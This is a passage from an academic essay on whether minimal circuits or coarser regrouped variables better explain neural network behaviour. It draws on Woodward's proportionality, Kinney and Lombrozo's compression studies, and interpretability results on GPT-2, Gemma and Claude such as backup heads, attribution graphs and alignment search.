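Woodward also requires an explanation to show explicitly what an outcome depends on, not merely to imply it. Fundamental physics may imply how the stock market will behave, but nobody would accept that as an explanation of a crash. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later explained superconductivity by showing what it depends on.

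A copy of GPT-2 small contains every dependence that any circuit could capture, and a researcher can find the effect of any intervention by running the model. The researcher is then in roughly the same position as Feynman. Pruning the model to 26 heads leaves far less to examine, but the heads and their weights still do not show which activations make the model output "Mary". The function in Woodward's concession would have to specify those activations.

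With eight shades, the function can be a list of the four that lead to pecking. An attention head has too many possible activations to list. A usable function would have to state in general terms which activations favour "Mary", and that statement would itself define a coarser variable. This seems the best answer to the claim that fine-grained circuits are no worse as explanations, at least for circuits whose components have many possible values.

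Woodward denies that the requirement is just a matter of convenience. Whether someone has exhibited a derivation is an objective fact, just as producing a proof differs from knowing that one exists. He even allows that a derivation can count as exhibited when no human can follow it. This makes the requirement less useful against fine-grained circuits, since a full printout of a network's arithmetic on one sentence would arguably pass. (It would still not display a pattern across sentences.)

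Woodward also means (P*) to compare only explanations that people can produce. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes this as the reply to the worry that fundamental physics would satisfy (P*) best. Nobody can explain a stock market that way, because nobody knows its exact physical state. The reply is weaker for a neural network, because researchers do know its exact state.

When people can produce both the coarse and the fine explanation, Woodward claims only that the coarse one is no worse. Even this claim depends on the system. He cites the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who observe that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. They couldn't do this if every microscopic detail mattered. Similarly, if a network handled each name by a different, unrelated method, there might be no coarse variable to find. So whether a coarse variable is available depends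 on more than convenience, but Woodward's reasons for choosing it over an equally complete fine one are mostly about human limitations.

### Why people favour compressed causal models

A preference for coarse variables could have a different source, namely the way people represent causes. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose that people trade compression against informativeness. They measure how informative a cause $C$ is about an effect $E$ by

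$$\text{CMI}(C, E) = \sum_{c,\,e} q(c)\,p(e \mid do(c))\,\log_2 \frac{p(e \mid do(c))}{p(e)}$$

where $q(c)$ is the probability that an intervention sets the cause to $c$. The result is the average number of bits that someone learns about the effect by learning which intervention took place. If $\hat{C}$ is a compressed version of $C$, the loss from using it is

$$L = \text{CMI}(C, E) - \text{CMI}(\hat{C}, E)$$

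Suppose interventions are equally likely to produce each of the eight shades in the pigeon network. Knowing the exact shade gives 1 bit about whether the network pecks. Knowing only whether the shade is red also gives 1 bit, so this compression loses no information about pecking. Knowing only whether the shade is scarlet gives about 0.14 bits, a loss of 0.86. Knowing which of its five states the minimal circuit is in also gives 1 bit. The circuit and the variable for redness are therefore equally informative, and only a preference for compression favors the variable for redness.

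Kinney and Lombrozo found evidence of such a preference in six studies with 2,364 participants. People favoured more compressed causal claims when other things were equal, and were more willing to lose information that did not bear on a decision they had to make. Their earlier paper, *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (2023), reported three studies in which people preferred compressed models and accepted some loss of information.

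The later studies also compared two kinds of compression: merging several values of a cause, and leaving out a background variable. Kinney and Lombrozo measured the loss in the same way for both and found no evidence that people treat them differently. This may help explain why a circuit with fewer components can seem more abstract, although the participants judged ordinary causal claims, not circuits.

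However, Kinney and Lombrozo cite experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people explaining a single event preferred concrete detail even when it did not help predict the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo regard explaining a single event as a different task from describing a general causal pattern. If they are right, people might want a finer-grained account of why a model gave one answer than of how it handles a whole class of sentences.

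These findings concern what people prefer, and a preference could simply reflect limited memory. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo's commentary on Woodward's work, also offers a justification for the preference. Suppose one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than the others to cause lung cancer. Someone who has decided to avoid lung cancer by not smoking at all has no use for the difference between brands, so a variable with the values smoker and non-smoker serves that person equally well. The omitted detail would not improve the decision even if remembering it took no effort. But this justification holds only for people with that decision to make, and a cigarette manufacturer might need to distinguish between brands.

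In reply, Woodward separates two reasons for giving up detail. One is what he calls a resource constraint, the difficulty of acquiring, storing or communicating the detail. The other is that a less detailed generalisation may apply to more situations, which he treats as a goal of causal reasoning in its own right. The second reason could support regrouping heads if the resulting variable also described other tasks or models. The same goal could also favour finer grain, as when Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it is useful for more effects. Woodward doubts that there is a single correct way to balance such goals against proportionality.

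## Whether minimal circuits report the right dependences

The case for fine-grained circuits assumes that a circuit captures everything the behaviour depends on, but minimal circuits often omit real dependences or include false ones. If they didn't, economy would be the only reason to prefer a coarser explanation. For example, a small change to the pigeon network produces a minimal circuit that gives the right output for every target but misrepresents what the network's behaviour depends on.

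### Two detectors for one colour

Suppose the network has two detectors, A and B, and each comes on whenever the target is red, whatever the shade. The network pecks if at least one is on, so a minimal circuit contains only one detector. Greedy pruning deletes whichever detector it reaches first and then has to keep the other.

If the circuit contains A, it gives the right output for every colour, so testing it on more colours would not reveal its fault. The fault appears only when someone switches detectors off while the target is red.

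| Detectors switched off | Full network | Circuit containing only A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pecks | Pecks |
| A | Pecks | Does not peck |
| B | Pecks | Pecks |
| A and B | Does not peck | Does not peck |

The circuit implies that the pecking stops when A is turned off, but in the full network B takes over, so this is a false dependence in Woodward's terms. The circuit also omits a real dependence, because the pecking depends on B once A is off. A researcher who pruned in the opposite order would end up with B alone, and the two circuits would give contradictory predictions about turning A off.

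One could read the circuit more modestly, as showing only that A is enough for pecking when B is off. That is true, and it is all the ablation test established. But it doesn't tell us how to stop the intact network from pecking. Someone who relied on it for that would switch off A, and the network would still peck.

A coarser variable avoids the error. If RED is 1 when at least one detector is on, then setting RED to 0 stops the pecking. But a circuit that contains both detectors also avoids the error, because it matches the full network in all four rows of the table. So this example counts against choosing the smallest circuit, but not against describing the network detector by detector.

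### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, where three Name Mover Heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed any copies of these heads, and the average logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the ablated model, they found that other heads had taken over the copying. They called the eight with the strongest direct effect Backup Name Movers.

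The backups are not exact duplicates. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like Name Movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the subject, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the model learns to cope with losing them.

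The smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues rejected contains the Name Movers but no backups, and it has the same fault as the circuit with only detector A. When they removed whole classes of heads from both this circuit and the full model, the full model did much better. They would still have chosen the smaller circuit if they had judged by faithfulness and size alone.

Someone who wants to know which heads produced "Mary" on an ordinary sentence can reasonably leave out the backups, because the Name Movers contribute most to that answer. But an explanation of what would happen without the Name Movers has to include the backups.

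Ablating components one at a time will not find this kind of redundancy, since switching off A or B alone changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) traces incomplete circuits to such arrangements, which it calls OR gates, and reports that standard methods often detect only part of an OR gate. It proposes combining noising and denoising. Noising runs the network on a normal input and gives one component an uninformative activation. Denoising runs it on an uninformative input and restores one component's normal activation.

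With a red target, noising A has no effect because B is still on. With a blue target, giving either A or B the value it has for red makes the network peck, so denoising detects both inputs to an OR gate. An AND gate needs both of its inputs, so noising detects them and denoising does not. A method that uses only one kind of intervention will therefore miss one kind of gate.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

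Backup heads act mainly after damage. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that GPT-2 also has many alternative circuits that are active all the time. They looked for sets of connections that can do a task while every other connection carries zero, and penalised each new search for reusing connections that earlier searches had found. On the indirect object task, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one, but they shared only 96 connections. After 20 searches, only 11 connections belonged to every circuit.

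These circuits were far from minimal, though. The 11 shared connections alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, so much of the difference between the circuits lies in connections that are hardly needed for the task. A defender of small circuits could say that pruning stopped too early.

But Chen and colleagues pruned further and found, among the 11 connections, a chain of three that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to a single attention head, and then to the output. Removing any connection from the chain cuts the output off from the input, so all three are indispensable there. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The model therefore does rely on these connections, but the chain wrongly implies that each one is necessary.

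Wang and colleagues had classed the head in the chain as a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the score of the right name in the full model. The chain keeps the connection that supplies what the head copies and drops those that direct its attention. The head therefore probably attends evenly to the whole sentence, and lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If so, the smallest circuit gets its answers by a method other than the full model's main one.

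In very small networks, researchers can count the alternative circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

For each of the 85 circuits, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate. They chose a boundary between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1, then checked whether the neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. On average, 536 interpretations fitted each circuit.

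They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. Both of the two algorithms they tried matched perfectly, with a total of 159 matches across different places in the network. In a second XOR network, they found 59 perfect circuits and tested 56 formulas, four of which matched.

A neuron in one of the 59 circuits shows how conflicting interpretations arise. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. If activations above 0.777 count as 1, the neuron represents "the inputs are not both 1". If the boundary is 0.987 instead, it represents "exactly one input is 1", which is already the answer. In one interpretation that uses the 0.987 boundary, the output neuron copies this neuron. In one that uses the 0.777 boundary, the output neuron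 ignores it and reverses the value of a different neuron.

Both interpretations fit all four possible inputs, but they imply different effects from overwriting the neuron. Such an intervention could help decide between them, but the check on logic gates uses only activations that arise on real inputs.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

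They considered preferring the sparsest circuit but found that "simplicity or sparsity cannot single out one explanation" in their experiments. They also questioned why one extra node should be enough to rule out a different explanation. We can safely say that each of the 85 circuits is enough to compute XOR, since all those claims can be true together. Showing that the network computes XOR through a particular circuit requires evidence other than that the circuit is minimal.

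Coarser explanations have the same problem. Both algorithms that matched the first network were more abstract than any circuit, and both had passed a test that uses interventions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that results from toy networks may not carry over to large language models, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

### Circuits found on different inputs

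A circuit can also be wrong because of the inputs researchers used to find it, as when testing only scarlet and blue targets left a single scarlet detector. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much the choice of inputs matters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or vocabulary but not the task itself. For each variant, they built a circuit from the highest-scoring 5% of a model's connections. They then tested whether that circuit did as well on another variant as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

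The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. None of GPT-2 small's seven pairs for the indirect object task worked in both directions. The pair that failed in both directions replaced names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit on each kind of sentence.

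| Circuit found on | Tested on names | Tested on letter labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letter labels | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The two circuits shared 30% of their combined connections. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant shared only 58%, so some of the difference is noise in the search. Failure in one direction is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both, because one mechanism might include the other.

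Searching on a wider range of inputs is the obvious remedy, but Rai and colleagues found a drawback when they deliberately mixed two tasks. They had an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama do addition and remember which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than ablating everything. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size, found using an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

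The mixed circuit was therefore faithful to both tasks, but 15% of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the boxes circuit. Nothing in its scores would tell a researcher that it combined two mechanisms. (The effect did not appear in every mixture when they used a cruder scoring method.)

The experiment also shows that these circuits contain many unnecessary connections. The mixed circuit kept only 43% of the connections in the addition circuit, with no loss of performance on addition. The results across variants therefore describe circuits of a fixed size, and truly minimal circuits might transfer even less well.

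Rai and colleagues propose grouping the inputs before searching for circuits. They score how much each connection contributes on each input, group inputs with similar scores, and find one circuit per group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the groups largely separated the two variants. In the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups. To separate variants of a single task, they also had to specify the number of groups.

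*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence. The method starts with the components that directly affect the answer. To find why an attention head among them attends to a particular word, it splits the head's input into signals, each the contribution of one earlier component along one direction in activation space. It then removes the most influential signals, by calculation, until the head would no longer attend to that word. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

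The distance between two circuits is the proportion of their combined signals that appear in only one of them. Clustering repeatedly merges the closest circuits, and the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster represents that cluster.

GPT-2 small's circuits for the indirect object task form two clean clusters, one for sentences that mention the indirect object before the subject and one for sentences that mention it after. Differences in wording hardly affect the clustering. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits form more clusters, which correspond to differences in wording. So researchers cannot tell from the task alone which differences between sentences they need to cover.

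Rai and colleagues found a similar effect of name order in GPT-2 small. The circuit they found on sentences where the indirect object comes first scored 0.52 on sentences where it comes second, while the circuit found on the second kind of sentence scored 0.85 on them. Chen and colleagues could not find a good circuit for the whole task without their three-connection chain, but they could when they searched on each name order separately.

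The two clusters share many components, including a Name Mover, head 9.9, but this head receives very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it receives a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as marking the second item in a pair, which picks out Kelly. When the indirect object comes first, that cue would pick out the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and when they were tested, only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that fitted better than chance. The signals differ between the two cases even if the descriptions are wrong.

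### What better pruning can repair

These failures have different causes, and pruning more carefully can deal with only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow test set | A scarlet detector passes a test on scarlet and blue | Use more varied inputs, with separate circuits where the mechanisms differ |
| Redundancy | The circuit contains one of two red detectors | Ablate components together and keep every working copy |
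| Wrong grain | Four detectors stand in for redness, or one head stands in for several signals | Define new variables |

A defender of small circuits can reply that the problems with narrow test sets and redundancy come from how people prune. Wider test sets, and the robustness guarantees that Hadad and colleagues offer for image circuits, address the first problem. Completeness tests catch circuits that leave out redundant components, and the circuit with only detector A would fail one.

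This reply is mostly right, and narrow test sets are not a problem only for circuits. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. Their three-step algorithm removes every repeated name, which leaves it with no answer, but GPT-2 small still preferred Mary 77% of the time. The algorithm is a much coarser description than the circuit, and it too failed on sentences unlike those used to develop it.

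More varied inputs may remove some of the redundancy. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study a narrow range of a model's behavior. Two heads that seem interchangeable on one kind of sentence may have different functions on others.

Correcting for redundancy means putting components back, so the circuit is no longer the smallest possible and doesn't meet the stricter definitions of minimality. In the example of the two detectors, the circuit is wrong because it is as small as possible.

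Completeness is also hard to establish. A thorough test would remove each subset of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the model, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. When they searched for subsets on which their circuit failed badly, it did about as badly as the smaller circuit without backups. The subsets they found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. So even the circuit they built with completeness in mind misrepresents some of what the model depends on.

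Suppose someone does find a complete circuit and tests it on every relevant input. In the original pigeon network, that circuit has four red detectors, and replacing them with a variable for redness would not correct any false dependence. Those who think a fine-grained circuit is no worse an explanation are then right that the choice is not about accuracy. The argument for redness has to be that it is more economical or shows the dependence more clearly.

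The wrong grain can also hide a real dependence, as merging heads that can fail separately would. For example, a circuit made of whole heads would include head 9.9 for both name orders, and ablating the head would confirm that it matters in both, but neither result would show that it responds to different cues in each. Franco and colleagues could see this because they included individual signals, not just heads, in their description before they began to trace the circuit.

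## Whether components can be regrouped into coarser variables

A coarser explanation of a circuit needs coarser variables. These exist only if the network contains groups of components, or groups of activations, whose members all have the same effect on later computation. The pigeon network has four interchangeable red detectors because its inventor put them there, but nobody designed the internal variables of a trained language model. Researchers have looked for them in two ways. Some group components that seem alike, while others start with a variable they expect the model to use and then search for it.

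### Pruning a graph and then grouping its features

In circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, pruning and regrouping are separate steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first change the units of analysis from neurons to features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

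They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the likely outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. They keep each attention head looking at the same positions as in the original run, which makes the input to every feature a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s w_{s \to t}\, a_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. Each term in the sum is one edge of the graph.

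Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. It typically leaves 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The researchers group the remaining features by hand into supernodes and treat each supernode as one node. For example, one of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. The researchers combine them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive connections to the same later nodes.

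Grouping features becomes more necessary as the dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became less general in larger dictionaries. The number of features in a circuit therefore depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose. Ameisen and colleagues call this a problem of features at the wrong level of abstraction, and describe grouping by hand as an ad hoc remedy that probably loses information.

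The cross-layer transcoder itself also regroups some features. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate dictionary for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the model itself contains that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

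### When a supernode can replace its features

A supernode can replace its features without loss only if they are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that which of them are active makes no further difference once the supernode's value is fixed. Ameisen and colleagues use a looser standard. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

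A made-up example shows why the same direction is not enough. Features A and B both feed two later nodes, P and Q. A has a weight of 2 on P and 1 on Q, while B has 1 on P and 2 on Q. The supernode's value is the sum of A and B.

| A | B | Supernode | Input to P | Input to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All four weights are positive, and the supernode has the value 3 in both rows, but the inputs to P and Q differ between the rows. In a graph built from sums, one number can exactly replace A and B only if their weights are proportional, meaning that some constant $c$ satisfies $w_{A \to t} = c\,w_{B \to t}$ for every later node $t$. The number is then $cA + B$.

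Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how cohesive their supernodes were, leaving readers to judge. They intervened on supernodes, usually by reversing the activation of every feature in one at once. Suppressing "Digital" this way weakened the later features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph. This shows that the group affects the acronym, but not that its three features are interchangeable, because the experiment did not move activity from one feature to another.

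### Grouping features by their descriptions

Annotating one graph by hand can take one or two hours, so several teams have tried to automate the work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the job to a language model, GPT-5 mini. Their graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini describes each feature, using five passages of text that activate it strongly and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
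2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named groups.
3. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and can leave a feature ungrouped.
4. It merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones.

GPT-5 mini is instructed to choose how coarse the groups should be based on the prompt. In a question about Dallas, features for neighbouring southern states might go in one group and Texas features in another. This is a rough form of proportionality, although the only evidence of each feature's effects is a list of the tokens it promotes or suppresses.

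The results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a judge model read a supernode's description and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to that supernode. In the other, it had to pick the five of ten passages that activate the supernode's features. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the first test and 50% on the second.

| Who made the groups | Features grouped | Supernodes | Correct feature | Correct passages |
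|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The pipeline did at least as well as people, to within a tenth of a point. But the first test favours the pipeline, which formed its groups by comparing descriptions, because the test measures whether the descriptions match. The pipeline and people did about equally well on the passages.

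The table also helps separate the effects of omission and merging. Graphs pruned to the level used here had about 585 features. If that holds for these 15 graphs, people kept one feature in 17 and then merged those about five to one. Most of the simplification in a hand-made diagram would then come from omission, even without counting the features already removed by the official pruning step.

When a question required an intermediate fact, the pipeline usually identified it. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first work out that the state is Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like this about states and countries, and the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two of the others it missed features that were present, and in one the pruned graph had no such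 features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. So Gemma-2-2B's answers seem to depend on representations as coarse-grained as "Texas".

On about 200 addition problems, however, the pipeline produced 1,885 supernodes, and a judge model decided that only 12 named a step in the arithmetic. About 65% named tokens in the problem, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and another 29% named the output of some number. Yet these groups scored well for coherence. In a sample of 20 graphs, the judge picked the correct feature 87% of the time and the correct passages 70% of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. A group of features that respond to digits is easy to recognise, even if the sum depends on how those features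 differ.

The choice of units also affects what share of them can be grouped. When Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on Gemma-2-2B's neurons, it placed 21.6% of them in supernodes, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. They suggest that many neurons do not correspond to a clean concept.

The method provides little evidence that the features in a group have interchangeable effects. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't account for where each feature is in the network or how the features influence one another. Their interventions, like Anthropic's, change a whole supernode at once.

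### Grouping features by their responses to related prompts

A feature's behaviour on one prompt can be misleading. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that is most active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it appears to detect that word. They had a language model write four or five related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and measured the feature on those. It responded to "is", "the" and "as" where they lead up to the word "capital", so they labelled it as a feature that promotes "capital".

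The pipeline uses fixed rules to sort features into four kinds and names each feature based on the tokens it responds to or promotes. Features of the same kind with the same name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including one for Texas, one for Austin and one for promoting the output "Austin".

The researchers tested the supernodes by trying to replace one entity with another. For example, while Gemma-2-2B read a question about Fort Wayne, which is in Indiana, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital. The swap succeeded if the model then gave the answer for Minnesota. They compared this with two baselines, one using the same number of random features from the same layers and the other using the most influential features in the graph, regardless of what those features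 represented.

| Type of question | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

In these figures, a swap counts as successful if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, and the researchers also tuned the strength of the intervention. With every relevant supernode included and one fixed strength, the success rate was only about 31% for capitals and 6% for books. The baselines' strengths were also tuned, so tuning alone does not explain the gap between them and the supernodes. The supernodes clearly contain features that represent the entities they are named after.

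Some evidence on whether all the features in a supernode do the same job comes from swaps in which the target was always Dallas, the only graph with hand-made supernodes. The hand-made supernodes worked for 38 of 49 other states and the automatic ones for 40. But swaps with the hand-made supernodes amplified about 4 features at a time, compared with about 97 for the automatic ones, so most of the features in the larger groups may have added little.

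The second result points the other way. When the researchers tried to make the model name the founder of Facebook, amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features failed at every strength they tried, and only the full set of 67 worked. If the features were interchangeable, a few of them turned up higher should have done the work of all 67. (This is not decisive, because very strong amplification can garble the output whatever the features stand for.)

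Some supernodes also seem too coarse. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the supernode stands for cities in Kansas generally. That variable would suit a question about which state a city is in, but this question also requires distinguishing the capital from other cities. They do not claim to have identified the variables that the model uses.

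### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Proportionality groups states by their effects, and one automated method comes fairly close to doing this. For each neuron in a circuit, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each leading candidate output. The paper calls these two lists the neuron's attribution profile.

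To compare two neurons on a prompt, they calculate the cosine similarity of the input lists, $a$, and of the output lists, $b$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They replace negative values with 0 and take the harmonic mean:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

If the input and output cosines are both 0.9, the similarity is 0.9. If the input cosine is 0.9 but the output cosine is only 0.1, the similarity falls to 0.18, and if the outputs are opposed, it is 0. The method averages this similarity over the prompts where both neurons are in the circuit. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into the number of clusters the researchers choose.

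The rule separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of neuron pairs in the same cluster had opposite effects on every candidate output, compared with 14% to 21% for standard clustering methods.

Ablating whole clusters also had sensible effects. Llama 3.1 8B normally answered the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the cluster for Dallas and Texas reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a cluster that promotes the names of capitals made the model answer "Texas" instead, as one would expect if it could still identify the state but no longer get from the state to its capital.

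But the clusters are only weakly separated. A silhouette score compares how similar a cluster's members are to one another and to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so a neuron with a weak effect can match one with a strong effect. And two neurons can favour the same answer through different intermediate steps, so no single variable could replace both in an account of those steps. Arora and colleagues zeroed or doubled whole clusters, but did not replace one neuron's activity with another's.

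### Searching for a variable chosen in advance

The alternative is to propose a coarse variable first and then look for it. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and several colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with interchange interventions. To look for a "state" variable in the capitals task, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Write down a causal model in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital.
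2. Choose a layer and a token position where the network might represent the state.
3. Run the network on a base question about Dallas and a source question about Oakland, and record the activations there as vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$.
4. Rotate both vectors, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate the result back and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation until the outputs match the causal model, which predicts "Sacramento" in this case, and then test it on new pairs of questions.

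If $R$ is the rotation and $d$ is the length of the vectors, the fourth step gives the network the activation

$$h' = R^{-1}\big([R h_s]_{1 \ldots k},\ [R h_b]_{k+1 \ldots d}\big)$$

The rotation is there because a network may spread one variable over many neurons that also carry other information. In that case no group of whole neurons would isolate the variable, but a few directions in activation space could.

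This test comes much closer to what regrouping requires than suppressing a supernode does. Oakland, Fresno and San Diego are all in California. If inserting the coordinates from any of them makes the network answer "Sacramento", then whatever else those coordinates encode about the city makes no difference to the answer. That is evidence of conditional irrelevance, at least for activations that real questions produce. The method needs some limit on how flexible the alignment can be, because otherwise almost any algorithm could appear to fit.

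Distributed alignment search has found coarse variables in language models. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of it to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, which had to say whether a price lay between two bounds. They found that the model uses two true-or-false variables, one for each bound.

One part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests methods for this kind of search. A method scores well if interventions on the part of the network it selects have the effects that a causal model predicts. Distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries similar to transcoders, did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the network's activation vectors. Searching for a particular variable therefore worked better than choosing among features trained without reference to one, which gives some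 reason to doubt that a circuit made of learned features will already have the right variables.

However, a researcher has to think of the variable before searching for it. The search can fail because the variable is absent, because the researcher looked in the wrong layer, or because the researcher wrongly assumed that the variable lies along a few directions. If the search succeeds, other variables may also fit. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms matched the same small network.

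### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Some behaviours may have no coarse variable of the kind people expect. When a language model adds numbers, for example, it may have no variable that represents the carry. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of working from right to left and carrying a one, as children learn to do. In Ameisen and colleagues' summary, some neurons respond to patterns in the numbers being added and others to patterns in the result, such as its approximate size or its remainder after division, and together they produce the answer.

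Later work has found more organisation than the word "bag" suggests. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

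So there are coarse variables here, such as "the sum ends in 5", even though they are not the ones taught at school. This variable groups together many pairs of digits, including 6 and 9, and 7 and 8. The model can't compute it in one step, because the input to a feature is the sum of a contribution from each number, $h(x, y) = g(x) + k(y)$. It follows that

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

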